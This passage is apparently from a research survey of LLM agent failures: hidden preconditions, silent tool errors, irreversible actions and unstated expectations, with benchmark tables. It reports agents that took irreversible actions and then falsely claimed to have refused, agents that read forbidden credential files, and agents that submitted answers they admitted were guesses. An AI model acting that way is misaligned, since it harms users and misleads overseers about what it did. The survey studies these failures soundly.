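A separate critic is another option, but it does not always help. *Opera* (2026) adds a critic to programming agents and filters the critic's notes before they reach the agent. When a model criticised its own work, only a third of its notes passed the filter, mainly because it kept raising new issues instead of following up on the one already open. Most notes from GPT-5.6 passed. The filter may be one reason self-criticism remained useful in this system.

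In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Bhat, Mohsin and Aali (2026) got much worse results with a small critic. The critic, Granite-4.2-8B, has 8 billion parameters and wrote a plan for each step of a ReAct-style loop. One of three Nemotron models from Nvidia proposed an action, and Granite reviewed it once against the policy and once against the evidence. The Nemotron model could revise its action up to two times.

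When Granite supplied plans and criticism to Nemotron models, success rates fell in eight of nine comparisons with the Nemotron models working alone and stayed level in the ninth. The comparisons covered shop and telecom tasks from τ²-bench and a third test that involves choosing among many tools. On the telecom tasks, Nemotron 3 Super's success rate fell from 51.8% to 28.1%. Because Granite wrote both the plans and the criticism, the criticism may not be responsible for the whole decline. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any second opinion is better than none.

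Tests that run as code are harder for an agent to explain away, and they give an agent that can run them a clearer signal that its work is finished. Vohra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 review a sample of the context manager's decisions from attempts where Opus 4.5 did both the work and the checking. It rated the validation of final answers as poor in 16% of the GAIA sample but in only 3% of the SWE-bench sample, where the agent could run tests. But the agent still has to run the tests. With plain ReAct on SWE-bench, Opus 4.5 tested its work appropriately in 78% of attempts and Qwen3-Coder in fewer than 5%.

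### Verdicts that do not control the action

A ReAct agent can correctly judge that its evidence is weak and still submit an answer, because nothing in the loop stops it from finishing. In 21% of the GAIA attempts with Opus 4.5, the agent admitted that it was guessing and submitted the answer anyway. Among attempts with wrong answers, the share was 47%. When the context manager had to approve the final answer, these shares fell to 15% and 32%.

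An agent may also act before it has decided whether the requirements are met, which is worse when it cannot undo the action. *CAST* (2026) describes a τ-bench task in which a customer wants to exchange a product. Before making the exchange, the agent has to check the maximum zoom, get the customer's explicit confirmation and ask which payment method to use. Qwen3-8B failed this task in all four attempts. An agent trained with criticism of its actions completed all three steps first and succeeded every time. A separately trained critic also caught the premature exchange and explained how to correct it. The researchers chose this single task as an illustration, so it does not show how often such a critic helps.

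A guard, meaning code outside the model that blocks an action when a rule is not met, can enforce a verdict. Bhat and colleagues built a program for the shop tasks that works largely as a guard. It checks each proposed change before it reaches the database. The customer must own the record and have agreed to the change, and every value must come from a record or from something the customer said. If the agent tells the customer that a change is done without having made the call, the program makes the agent try again. Code does part of the checking, and Granite answers narrow questions, with the code verifying its answers.

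The table compares success rates on the 114 shop tasks, in percent.

| Acting model | Alone | With Granite as planner and critic | With the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 75.4 | 71.9 | 82.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 64.0 | 64.0 | 83.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 79.8 | 69.3 | 79.8 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The program did much better than the planner and critics on the same token budget, but it did not improve results for Super. Across all three tests, it used 4.7 to 9.8 times as much computation as the acting model alone.

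The researchers also relied on hundreds of successful trajectories that a stronger model had produced on similar tasks to build the program. Their first version, written by hand, scored 72.8% with Lightning, no better than Lightning alone. The score rose to 82.5% only after an automatic search added rules drawn from the trajectories.

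## Preconditions that appear only when an action fails

A user who asks an agent to pay a friend through Venmo does not mention logging in, but the payment will fail until the agent logs in. An agent often discovers a hidden precondition like this through an error message, which adds the missing requirement to its context. The agent may still respond badly to the error, and some failures produce no error message or produce one only after the action has caused harm.

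### Goals that the instruction leaves out

Liu and colleagues, who developed the Verify-Backtrack Loop, model a task as a set of goals

Ψ = {ψ₁, ψ₂, …, ψₘ}

where ψₘ is the completed task and the others are intermediate goals. They write ψᵢ ≺ ψⱼ when ψᵢ is a precondition of ψⱼ, so that no action can achieve ψⱼ until ψᵢ holds. The agent doesn't see the full state of the environment, and it succeeds if ψₘ holds within B actions, where B is the step limit.

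Suppose an agent has to pay Nancy for food through Venmo, and Nancy's details are in a phone app that also requires a login. The hidden order is

log in to phone app ≺ find Nancy ≺ pay Nancy

log in to Venmo ≺ pay Nancy

The instruction mentions only the payment, but the agent needs to log in to both apps before it can pay. It can log in to the two apps in either order.

If a payment call fails because the agent isn't logged in, resending or rewording the call won't work. The agent has to switch to a different goal first, which is logging in. An agent that discovers k preconditions one at a time by failing also wastes at least k actions.

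### What an error message adds

In AppWorld, calling a protected app without logging in returns error 401, a standard web code for missing or invalid credentials. The error puts the login requirement in the agent's context, so even an agent with no experience of the app can check whether an earlier call returned an access token, the code that proves a login. In ALFWorld, a failed action returns "Nothing happens", which doesn't identify a requirement to check.

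Different errors call for different responses. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes temporary errors, which justify repeating the call, from errors in the arguments, which the agent should correct. If the agent lacks a permission that it cannot obtain, it should stop and tell the user. If a precondition is missing, the agent should satisfy it and then return to the original call.

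Models often choose the wrong response even when the error message is clear. After a temporary error, five of the six open models in Woo and colleagues' first experiment retried the call at most 37% of the time. The same models almost always responded correctly when the researchers removed the failed call and described the error in a note in the user's turn.

However, removing the failed call had a serious side effect in Llama models. After an error it could not fix, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases when it received the ordinary error message, but in only 2% when a note replaced the failed call. It stopped every time when the failed call stayed in the context and the note came after it. The note said in both cases that retrying would not help, so an agent's response depends partly on where the error appears in its context, not just on what the message says.

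Agents recover from many errors without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded attempts at desktop and web tasks. The agents recovered from 54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, typically within two or three steps. Many of the errors, such as typing into the wrong field, had nothing to do with preconditions.

Recovering from one error seems to help agents recover from later errors in the same attempt. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. But partial recovery helped little with completing tasks. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably explain part of this difference.

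### A shared dinner on Venmo

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AppWorld task about a shared dinner. The agent, which uses Qwen3.5-9B, has to identify the user's roommates, send them payment requests for the taxi, and pay Nancy for the food.

The ReAct agent called the protected apps without a token and got error 401. It then alternated between more unauthorised calls, login attempts with wrongly formatted arguments, and unhelpful documentation searches until it ran out of steps. It passed 1 of the task's 10 tests. With the Verify-Backtrack Loop, the same model logged in, sent the requests and the payment, and passed all 10.

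The ReAct agent had the information it needed, since it could see from the error that a token was missing. But a plain ReAct context is a list of events that doesn't mark which goal the agent is working on, why that goal matters, or where to resume after a detour. The agent has to work this out again at every step.

Other agents also often respond to a failure by trying similar actions. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and introduced one fault per attempt. Depending on the fault, the agents then called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of attempts. They rarely repeated the call exactly (0.8% to 1.8%), so most of these retries varied the call. Changing the arguments can fix a badly written call, but it doesn't help when the agent must log in first.

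The dinner case is weaker evidence about hidden preconditions than it first appears. The user's request did not mention logging in, but the prompt shared by all the agents explained how to do it, and the ReAct agent's worked example was a Venmo payment that included a login. The case therefore shows an agent failing to apply a rule it had been given.

### The goal stack

The Verify-Backtrack Loop chooses actions as ReAct does and adds a goal stack, a list in which the agent works only on the top item. The original instruction is at the bottom. If the current goal turns out to require another goal first, the controller puts that goal on top, and the agent returns to the interrupted goal afterwards.

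| Operation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Verify | The model judges whether the current goal serves the task and whether the agent can attempt it now |
| Push | The controller puts a missing precondition on top of the stack |
| Pop | The controller removes a completed goal and returns to the one below |
| Diagnose | After two failures in a row on one goal, the model classifies the cause |
| Backtrack | The controller drops the current goal and returns to the one it came from |

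Verification takes place when a goal becomes active, after a failure, and after an important change in the environment. It checks separately whether the agent can attempt the goal yet and whether the goal serves the task, because the two problems need different repairs. The controller pushes a precondition if the goal is useful but the agent cannot attempt it yet, and backtracks to replace the goal if it does not serve the task.

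Diagnosis attributes repeated failures to one of four causes: a missing precondition, a bad division of the task, a temporary error, or a dead end. The controller responds to a missing precondition with a push and to a temporary error with a retry. It backtracks if the task was badly divided or has reached a dead end.

In the dinner task, the stack changed as follows:

[settle the dinner] → 401 → [settle the dinner, log in] → tokens received → [settle the dinner]

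After the first 401 error, the controller triggered verification before the agent made another protected call. The model classified the goal as correct but blocked, and identified login as the missing precondition.

The stack can hold at most six goals, and each proposed precondition has to be concrete and new, so the agent can't keep inventing preconditions forever. "Read the documentation", for example, doesn't qualify. The controller also keeps short notes on what worked and what failed, but it deletes them when the task ends and can't use them in later tasks.

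The controller used diagnosis and backtracking in another task, where the user wanted to request $13 from Stacy. After two failed searches, it dropped the search goal and returned to the request, which the agent then sent correctly, passing all seven tests. Liu and colleagues also tried ReflAct, an earlier method that replaces ReAct's thoughts with reflections on how the current state relates to the goal. That agent found Stacy but sent the $13 instead of requesting it. Venmo accepted the payment, so no error revealed the mistake. Plain ReAct made the right request and failed only the test of its final answer.

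### Results by model

The table gives the success rates, in percent, that Liu and colleagues report. AppWorld has a normal set of 168 tasks and a harder Challenge set of 417.

| Benchmark | Model | No thoughts | ReAct | ReflAct | Verify-Backtrack Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld Normal | Qwen3.5-9B | 14.29 | 17.26 | 22.62 | 35.71 |
| AppWorld Normal | GPT-4o | 17.86 | 48.81 | 47.62 | 50.00 |
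| AppWorld Normal | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.02 | 60.12 | 61.31 | 66.07 |
| AppWorld Challenge | Qwen3.5-9B | 7.43 | 8.63 | 13.19 | 30.70 |
| AppWorld Challenge | GPT-4o | 10.55 | 30.22 | 28.54 | 31.65 |
| AppWorld Challenge | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.13 | 56.12 | 48.68 | 59.95 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.40 | 81.34 | 86.57 | 87.31 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-4o | 67.16 | 85.07 | 93.28 | 94.78 |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.64 | 84.33 | 86.57 | 94.78 |
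| ScienceWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.80 | 33.18 | 36.97 | 47.39 |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-4o | 35.55 | 50.71 | 51.66 | 57.35 |
| ScienceWorld | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.92 | 57.82 | 66.35 | 71.56 |

The new method came first in every row, but its margins varied widely. On AppWorld Challenge, it raised the number of tasks that Qwen solved from 36 to 128. GPT-4o improved from 126 to 132 and DeepSeek from 234 to 250, and gains that small could be due to chance.

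The controller's login reminders may have helped the stronger models less because those models could already follow the login instructions in the prompt. Strong models can still benefit from a controller, since DeepSeek gained almost 14 points on ScienceWorld, about as much as Qwen.

The ALFWorld gains may have little to do with hidden preconditions. DeepSeek's largest improvement there, from 58.8% to 94.1%, was on tasks where the agent must put away two objects. These tasks are probably hard because the agent has to keep track of a stated requirement. ReflAct, which doesn't use a stack, also came within one or two games of the new method with Qwen and GPT-4o.

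The extra checks cost tokens. Liu and colleagues report the costs for Qwen, shown here in thousands of tokens.

| Benchmark | ReAct, per attempt | New method, per attempt | ReAct, per solved task | New method, per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld Normal | 138.9 | 221.5 | 804.8 | 620.2 |
| AppWorld Challenge | 223.3 | 448.5 | 2,587.5 | 1,460.9 |
| ALFWorld | 63.1 | 67.1 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
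| ScienceWorld | 66.6 | 162.5 | 200.7 | 342.9 |

On AppWorld, the new method used more tokens per attempt but fewer per solved task. On ScienceWorld, it used more tokens by both measures. All the methods had the same limit on actions but not on tokens, so the experiment doesn't show what ReAct could do with an equal token budget, for example by attempting a task twice.

Liu and colleagues also removed verification and diagnosis one at a time. The full method beat both reduced versions in every comparison, but a reduced version did worse than plain ReAct in 11 of 24 comparisons. GPT-4o without diagnosis scored below ReAct on all four test sets, including 39.29% against 48.81% on AppWorld Normal. A goal stack can thus hurt performance if the agent keeps working on a badly chosen goal that nothing removes.

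The exception is Qwen on AppWorld, which still solved 28.06% of the Challenge tasks without verification and 28.54% without diagnosis, compared with 8.63% with ReAct. Either component can push a missing login onto the stack, which may be why either one alone was nearly enough.

### Wrong values without an error

A tool can also fail by returning a wrong value in the right format. The Verify-Backtrack Loop has no special protection against this, because its diagnosis starts only after the agent detects repeated failures.

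In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared failures with and without an error message. Their benchmark has 327 shopping-related tasks and 1,665 tools. An agent has to search for suitable tools and collect several intermediate facts, such as an order number, that the request does not ask for. Every task requires at least five tool calls.

The researchers then blocked useful tools by replacing them with three kinds of substitute. Some returned an explicit error, such as "endpoint unavailable". Others returned nonsense as if it were data, such as `refund_status=tuna`. The third kind did a related but different job, such as looking up an order's status instead of its refund. There was always at least one way left to reach the answer.

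GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks when no tools were blocked, around 30% when only one route remained, and 11.36% when that route was the longest. With the same tools blocked, silent failures lowered accuracy more than explicit errors or misleading tools did for every model compared.

In an analysis of four models, the agents never passed an explicit error message to a later tool as data, but they passed on the value from a silent failure in 42.2% of cases (55.9% for GPT-5.4). A person would see that "tuna" is not a refund status, but the agent received the value where it expected an answer, and its later calls could look normal.

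Even without blocking, the agents had trouble returning to a workable plan. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some useful calls, then a useless one, and never made progress again. Across the four models, the agent's search results already included a useful tool before 78.0% of the useless calls in failed attempts. Liu, Lin and colleagues also tried telling agents to keep going whenever they were about to finish with a wrong answer, but most models gained less than 5 percentage points.

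Kraishan measured how often agents notice a fault, based on their written responses. The agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of attempts when the tool returned an error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms. Adding an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference for the two Claude models that received it.

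A more specific warning can help. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) warned agents that tools might fail and outlined how to respond. When a tool silently returned a wrong result on its first call, this raised the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 6.75% to 43.25%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 5.75% to 27.75%. Both models still did far worse than they did with working tools. A larger model is not a reliable remedy either. Among the open models they tested, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary task success but only 5 points in recovery from faults.

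The harness can also cause silent failures. When a model wrote several calls at once, the loop used in *When Tools Fail* ran only the first but kept all of them in the context. As *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) points out, the model later treated the skipped calls as if they had run. The fix was to store each reply only up to its first call.

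### Constraints that appear one at a time

Clear feedback is not always enough when a task has many hidden conditions. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 307 household tasks. For example, an agent might have to plan how to remove wrinkles from a suit without knowing that the house has no iron or that the user worries about tools that produce a lot of heat. The agent proposes a plan, a simulated user reveals only the constraints that this plan breaks, and the agent tries again.

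At the middle level of difficulty, each task had an average of about 20 constraints on the available tools and 22 on what the user would accept. GPT-5 did best, with 67.75% of its final plans meeting every constraint and passing a quality check. Many plans met every constraint but would not have done the job well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, found a plan that broke no constraints in 91.21% of tasks, but only 34.53% of its final plans also passed the quality check.

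The agents also broke constraints they already knew about, and about 18% of attempts ended early because the agent did this twice in a row without uncovering anything new. To see whether forgetting was the cause, Liu, Qian and colleagues repeated all the known constraints at every turn. This typically raised the share of plans that met the constraints by 5 to 15 points, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models. So the agents had some trouble keeping track of the constraints and more trouble finding a good plan that satisfied them.

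The user's constraints were harder to satisfy than those on the available tools. One preference, such as avoiding heat, can rule out many tools at once. The simulated user always objected when a plan broke a preference, which makes the benchmark easier than a real task in which nobody objects. The agents also only described their plans, so a bad proposal used up a turn but did no damage.

### When the first error comes too late

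Trial and error is much riskier when an action has lasting effects. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent should check that it can rebook before cancelling. If it cancels first, the airline accepts the cancellation, and the error appears only when the agent tries to book the new seat and finds that there is none.

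In the formal account, an available seat is a precondition of the whole task but not of the cancellation, so the environment does not stop the agent from cancelling. The Verify-Backtrack Loop could return to the earlier goal after the booking failed but could not restore the old ticket, because backtracking changes only the plan.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by what it takes to undo them. Some, such as a search, change nothing, and some have an exact inverse. Others have effects that the agent can make up for only with some loss, or not at all. If new information shows that an action of this last kind was a mistake, a better model or prompt cannot remove the loss. The paper recommends changing the tools so that more actions are reversible, or postponing the irreversible steps.

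Agents do not reliably raise a problem before they act. *AgentAbstain* describes agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), some agents cancelled a record even though another record also matched the request. Under one test condition, when Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with an irreversible action, its final message mentioned the other match 63% of the time, but the cancellation had already gone through.

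An error message can lead to a harmful retry. If a payment call times out, the payment may still have gone through, and repeating the call could charge the user twice. Woo and colleagues recommend checking what happened to the first call before retrying, unless the tool is known to be safe to repeat. For a payment, the agent could look at the account's recent transactions.

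## Expectations that nobody states and no error reveals

If a user asks for a conference hotel without saying that it should be near the venue, a ReAct agent has nothing to check, because the prompt doesn't contain the condition and the booking site doesn't enforce it.

The agent can still meet the expectation if it raises the condition itself. It may know from training that conference guests want to stay near the venue. It may also look for clues, for example by finding the venue's address and comparing it with the hotel's. Once the agent writes "the hotel should be near the venue" as a thought, the condition is in its context, and the agent can check it just as it checks the price limit.

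Suppose the agent raises an unstated condition with probability a, and then meets it with probability p. If the agent doesn't raise the condition, it meets it only by luck, with probability b. Then

P(met) = a · p + (1 − a) · b

Suppose an agent checks an unstated condition 30% of the time, meets it 95% of the time when it checks, and meets it 40% of the time when it doesn't. Overall, it meets the condition 56.5% of the time. Perfect checking would raise this only to 58%, whereas checking twice as often would raise it to 73%. For a stated requirement, the rate of checking is much closer to 100% because the prompt already contains the condition.

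### The same tasks with and without the rules

Researchers can measure the effect of leaving rules out of the prompt by running an agent on the same tasks twice, once with the rules and once without them. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) did this in *SPOC* with ReAct agents that control a simulated one-armed household robot. Every task involves a hazard, such as fire, water or breakage. The rules may require an agent to close a tap within three steps of opening it, or to clean a bowl before putting an apple in it.

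The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed without breaking a safety rule, and the share of sub-goals they reached, in percent.

| Model | Safe completion, rules stated | Safe completion, rules unstated | Sub-goals, rules stated | Sub-goals, rules unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 24.0 | 0.0 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| o4-mini | 28.0 | 1.3 | 43.7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.0 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 12.4 |
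| GPT-OSS-20B | 13.3 | 0.0 | 22.3 | 15.6 |

Without the rules, nine of the ten models never completed a task safely. Two variants of the ReAct prompt did little better with GPT-5 mini, with safe completion rates below 3%. The drop is too large to be chance, even though the benchmark has only 25 tasks. Over three runs, removing the rules took GPT-5 mini from 18 safe completions in 75 attempts to none, and o4-mini from 21 to one.

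The drop may still make the models seem to know less about safety than they do. A sensible agent could guess that it should turn off a tap, but not that it has exactly three steps to do so. The agents also reached fewer sub-goals without the rules, so the rules may have helped them with the rest of the task.

AM-Bench found a similar weakness in agents on a larger scale. Huang, Li and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses on 48 command-line and office tasks. When the prompt stated every requirement, the agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs, and in 76.5% of runs they did so without breaking a constraint. When the researchers left out the constraints, the agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs but broke at least one constraint in every completed run. Only 4.7% of all runs respected the constraints.

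In one task, the agent has to set the access permissions of a directory, and it fails if it reads a forbidden profile or credential file along the way, even if the final permissions are right. A user who looked only at the finished work would not notice this violation. But an agent cannot always guess which files are off limits, so a score of zero does not mean the agents were careless every time.

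A fairer test would include only requirements that the agent could have discovered. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) presents such a test, TiGanEval, built from 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. In its main example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through, with only the confirmation lost. An agent that follows the instruction literally will therefore charge customers twice. No error appears when it writes the code, so the user learns of the mistake only after customers have been charged.

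Each task has five requirements, and the short instruction covers at most two of them. Human reviewers checked that an agent could infer the rest from the project's code, records or behaviour. Even so, the success rates of eight frontier models were 53 (GPT-5.6-Sol) to 67 percentage points lower with the short instruction than with a full one. The agents could submit their work up to four times, and a simulated user told them what had gone wrong, but this did not close the gap. Many failed because they never opened the record that would have answered the question, or because they fixed the reported case and missed the rule behind it.

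Real instructions have similar gaps. Liu, Liu and colleagues also examined 100 recorded sessions between programmers and agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions omitted a requirement that later proved necessary. Users added requirements later, and an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful ones from the project itself.

Sometimes a request only implies a requirement. In *MolDesignBench*, Jeong, Ko and colleagues (2026) asked agents to design molecules for a research project, described in enough detail that a chemist could work out roughly what properties the molecules needed. When they replaced the description with explicit numerical ranges, Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 19% to 35% on designing new molecules and from 25% to 38% on improving existing ones.

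About 5 of the 16 points of that gain came from recognising impossible tasks rather than from designing better molecules. A tenth of the tasks are impossible, and an agent succeeds at those by saying so. With explicit ranges, Qwen3-235B recognised 90% of the impossible design tasks, up from 41%. The explicit version made complete solutions more common, but the average share of constraints the model met on feasible design tasks fell from 64% to 55%.

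TravelPlanner, a benchmark that Xie, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, scores travel plans on both stated and unstated conditions. The request states conditions such as a budget, and the scoring program also applies common-sense rules that the request leaves out, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. An agent that used GPT-4 and gathered information with ReAct met every condition on only 0.6% of the trips. It did badly on the stated conditions too, so we can't learn much from this result about the difference between the two kinds. The result is also out of date, because Hao, Chen and colleagues later had a language model translate the requests into a form that a mathematical solver could handle, and succeeded on 93.9% of them. But a solver can apply only rules that have been made explicit, so this doesn't show that agents have learned to infer them.

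### Requests to a phone assistant

The *Implicit Intelligence* benchmark consists of 205 short requests to a phone assistant. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter give the agent three to five apps or settings to operate and up to 50 steps. At each step, the agent writes a thought and one action, as in ReAct. It can learn the state of the phone only by taking an action that reports it, and it cannot ask the user anything. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone from a written specification, and wrong actions generally succeed without a warning.

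In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can share a podcast, with one earbud each. Connecting the AirPods satisfies the literal request, but two people sharing a pair also need mono audio, or each will hear only one stereo channel. The phone's audio balance is also set far to one side, so one of them would hear much less than the other. GPT-5 read the audio settings, switched to mono, centred the balance and restarted the podcast, which had paused when the settings changed. Across 11 models, 89% turned on mono audio but only 11% also centred the balance.

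GPT-5.2-pro had the highest success rate of the 16 models, at 48.3%. GPT-5 reached 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 38.5%. The researchers selected for difficulty, so these rates do not measure how often an assistant would disappoint someone in daily use. A model drafted each scenario and kept revising it until another model failed. The researchers then discarded scenarios that all or none of the leading models passed.

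All 16 models are older than the current generation, and progress between versions was uneven. GPT-5.1 scored 20.5%, less than half GPT-5's score. The TiGanEval results suggest that newer models still have the problem, at least in software and research tasks.

Longer reasoning raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 points, well within the margin of error, and the other models gained nothing or got slightly worse. A more common fault was acting before checking the environment. In one case the user wanted captions during a lecture. Most agents turned on captions on the phone, although a single tool call would have shown that the sound was playing through an Apple TV with its own caption settings. Agents skipped this kind of check in 73% of the scenarios where it mattered. When asked to archive old documents, 68% of agents did not check whether a file was still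 under legal review.

These failures are consistent with how the loop works. More reasoning about the same context cannot reveal that the sound is coming from another device. The agent needs another observation, and it will look for one only if its reasoning suggests that something is missing.

Some of the expectations are debatable. One scenario requires the agent to turn the phone's background sounds back on after the user has finished reading, assuming the user wanted silence only for a while. Two independent experts had to agree that each expectation was reasonable, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that users from other cultures or age groups might have different expectations.

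### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

An agent may overlook an expectation because it lacks information about it or because it fails to apply information it already has. The agent needs more information in the first case and a better way to use its information in the second.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied this with single questions rather than agents. Their best-known example asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models have answered "walk", because the distance is short, although a car wash is of little use without the car. The researchers wrote 100 such scenarios, each in four versions:

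- the original, where the hidden condition applies but the text does not state it
- a version changed so that the condition no longer applies
- the original with the condition stated in one sentence
- the original with an irrelevant sentence of similar length

Stating the condition improved accuracy for all 14 models. GPT-5.4's accuracy, for example, rose from 82.2% to 93.8%. Adding the irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy for all of them, so the improvement came from the content of the stated condition, not just from the extra text.

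Removing the condition from the questions shows that a correct answer can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 got 88.6% of the original questions right but only 60.4% of those with the condition removed, because it often gave the cautious answer when there was no longer a reason to. Seven models clearly showed this pattern, while GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B did better when the condition did not apply.

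The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the internal activity of two open models whether the hidden condition applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Yet the strength of this signal was only weakly related to the answer each model preferred (correlations of 0.13 and 0.22). The researchers conclude that the models represent the condition but do not reliably use it.

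Researchers tested this by copying internal activity from the model as it read the version that states the condition into the same model as it read the version that omits it. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting wrong one by about 590 (e^6.38). It had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

The evidence is suggestive but too weak to support the title's claim. The probe separates two versions of a text, but may do so from the difference in wording alone. The copied activity came from a prompt that stated the condition, so the Qwen result shows that the model can act on the condition once it is supplied, but not that the model already had that knowledge. The accuracy figures give more modest support for the same view. Models that answer most of the original questions correctly must have much of the relevant knowledge, but they apply it unevenly.

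For agents, each explanation probably holds in some cases. A model has learned that double charges are bad, so a payment agent that ignores them is failing to use that information. But an agent can't work out from general knowledge which output device a particular phone is using.

### Writing more down

The most direct remedy is to state the expectations. Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested this in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* with 72 people who had taken courses in writing software requirements. Each used ChatGPT-4o to write a small Python program, such as one that suggests free times for a meeting. That task mentioned "typical working hours" without defining them.

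A third of the participants started straight away. Another third first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints, assumptions and acceptance criteria. The rest first filled in a longer template, which also asked what must always be true, what the program must never do, and how it should handle unusual cases and choose between equally good results. The researchers ran every program against 33 tests that the participants had not seen.

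| Preparation | Average failed tests, of 33 | Tests of rules that must always hold: share failed | Tests for unsupported assumptions: share failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.54 | 92.7% | 58.3% |
| Short template | 19.67 | 85.4% | 49.5% |
| Long template | 11.38 | 31.5% | 23.6% |

The short template made little difference, while the long one nearly halved the failures. The templates prompted people to think of the missing rules but did not contain them. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test, so many expectations remained unstated even with the long template.

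The three groups differ significantly overall (p < 0.001). In a more conservative model that accounts for the task and for uneven variation in the results, the long template cut failures by an estimated 52%, but the effect is no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205). The participants also used an older chat model, not an agent that could inspect a project by itself.

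The long template also changed how people judged their results. Those who wrote no specification overestimated their programs' test scores by about 23 percentage points, while those who used the long template underestimated theirs by about 22. People who have written down what could go wrong seem less inclined to trust code just because it looks plausible.

A fuller specification takes time to write, and it can include only what the user knows. The shop owner in the payment example could not have written "do not charge anyone twice when the confirmation is lost" before learning that confirmations were getting lost.

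### Listing likely conditions before acting

An agent can also try to write the missing specification itself. Before it acts, it could list the conditions that probably apply and then treat them as if the user had stated them. A ReAct agent needs only a single thought step to do this.

Listing a task's preconditions can lead an agent to apply ones that don't belong. When Li, Krishnan and Padman told ten models to list the preconditions before answering, accuracy rose by about 4 points on the original questions but fell by about 38 points on the questions where the condition no longer applied. Asking the models to reason step by step, to break down the goal, or to imagine that a key resource was missing produced the same pattern. Once a model had mentioned a condition, it tended to answer as if the condition applied, whether or not it did. For example, a model that has just written "a car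 wash needs a car" may still recommend driving to someone who only wants to buy a gift voucher there.

An agent has an advantage over a model answering a single question because it can look for evidence that a listed condition applies. Telling an agent to look seems to help. On TiGanEval, agents told to treat the request as evidence, inspect the project and run experiments met more of the requirements than agents told to follow the request literally, by 16 to 34 points. They still fell well short of their results with full instructions.

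*AURA* (2026) reports a smaller gain from making the agent infer the user's intention before it looks for information. The test uses 100 questions whose literal wording doesn't state what the person wants to know, and the agent has tools for finding out about the other people in the scene. A system that answered literally covered 22% of the unstated needs, a ReAct-style agent covered 73%, and the agent that inferred the intention first covered 80%. So a ReAct agent can do fairly well when it has tools designed to find the missing facts. A small judge model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the scores, so they are approximate.

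Another option is to check the list before using it. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Reasoning and Action*, did this for travel-booking conversations, where a typical unstated condition is that a guest can't check in to a hotel before their flight lands. One language model proposes conditions. A second model judges each one by questioning the first model for up to five rounds, and discards any that the first model cannot justify. The remaining conditions go to a separately trained program that chooses what to do next.

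With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in both roles, the system succeeded in 72% of simulated conversations on one benchmark, compared with 38% for the trained program alone. Success fell sharply when the researchers removed the judge and used the proposed conditions directly, which supports the idea that an unchecked list can do harm. But the models were small and fairly old, and the system is not a ReAct agent, so the size of the benefit may not carry over.

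### Asking the user

A ReAct agent can ask the user a question as an ordinary action and receive the answer as an observation. The difficulty is knowing when to ask and what to ask about.

Agents tend to ask for clarification too rarely. *AgentAbstain* cites earlier benchmarks in which ten models had this problem, especially later in a conversation, and in which agents made up missing details for a tool call instead of asking for them. One reason, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), is that developers mainly train models to answer questions, not to decide whether they need more information.

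The harness makes a difference as well. In AM-Bench, agents in the harness NullClaw asked a question in 26.6% of runs with unclear instructions. In the other three harnesses, the same models asked in only 8.5% to 10.7%. Nobody answered these questions during the test, so Huang, Li and colleagues estimated what an answer would have achieved. If an agent asked a question, they replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the fully specified task:

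estimated success = (1 − C) · J + C · F

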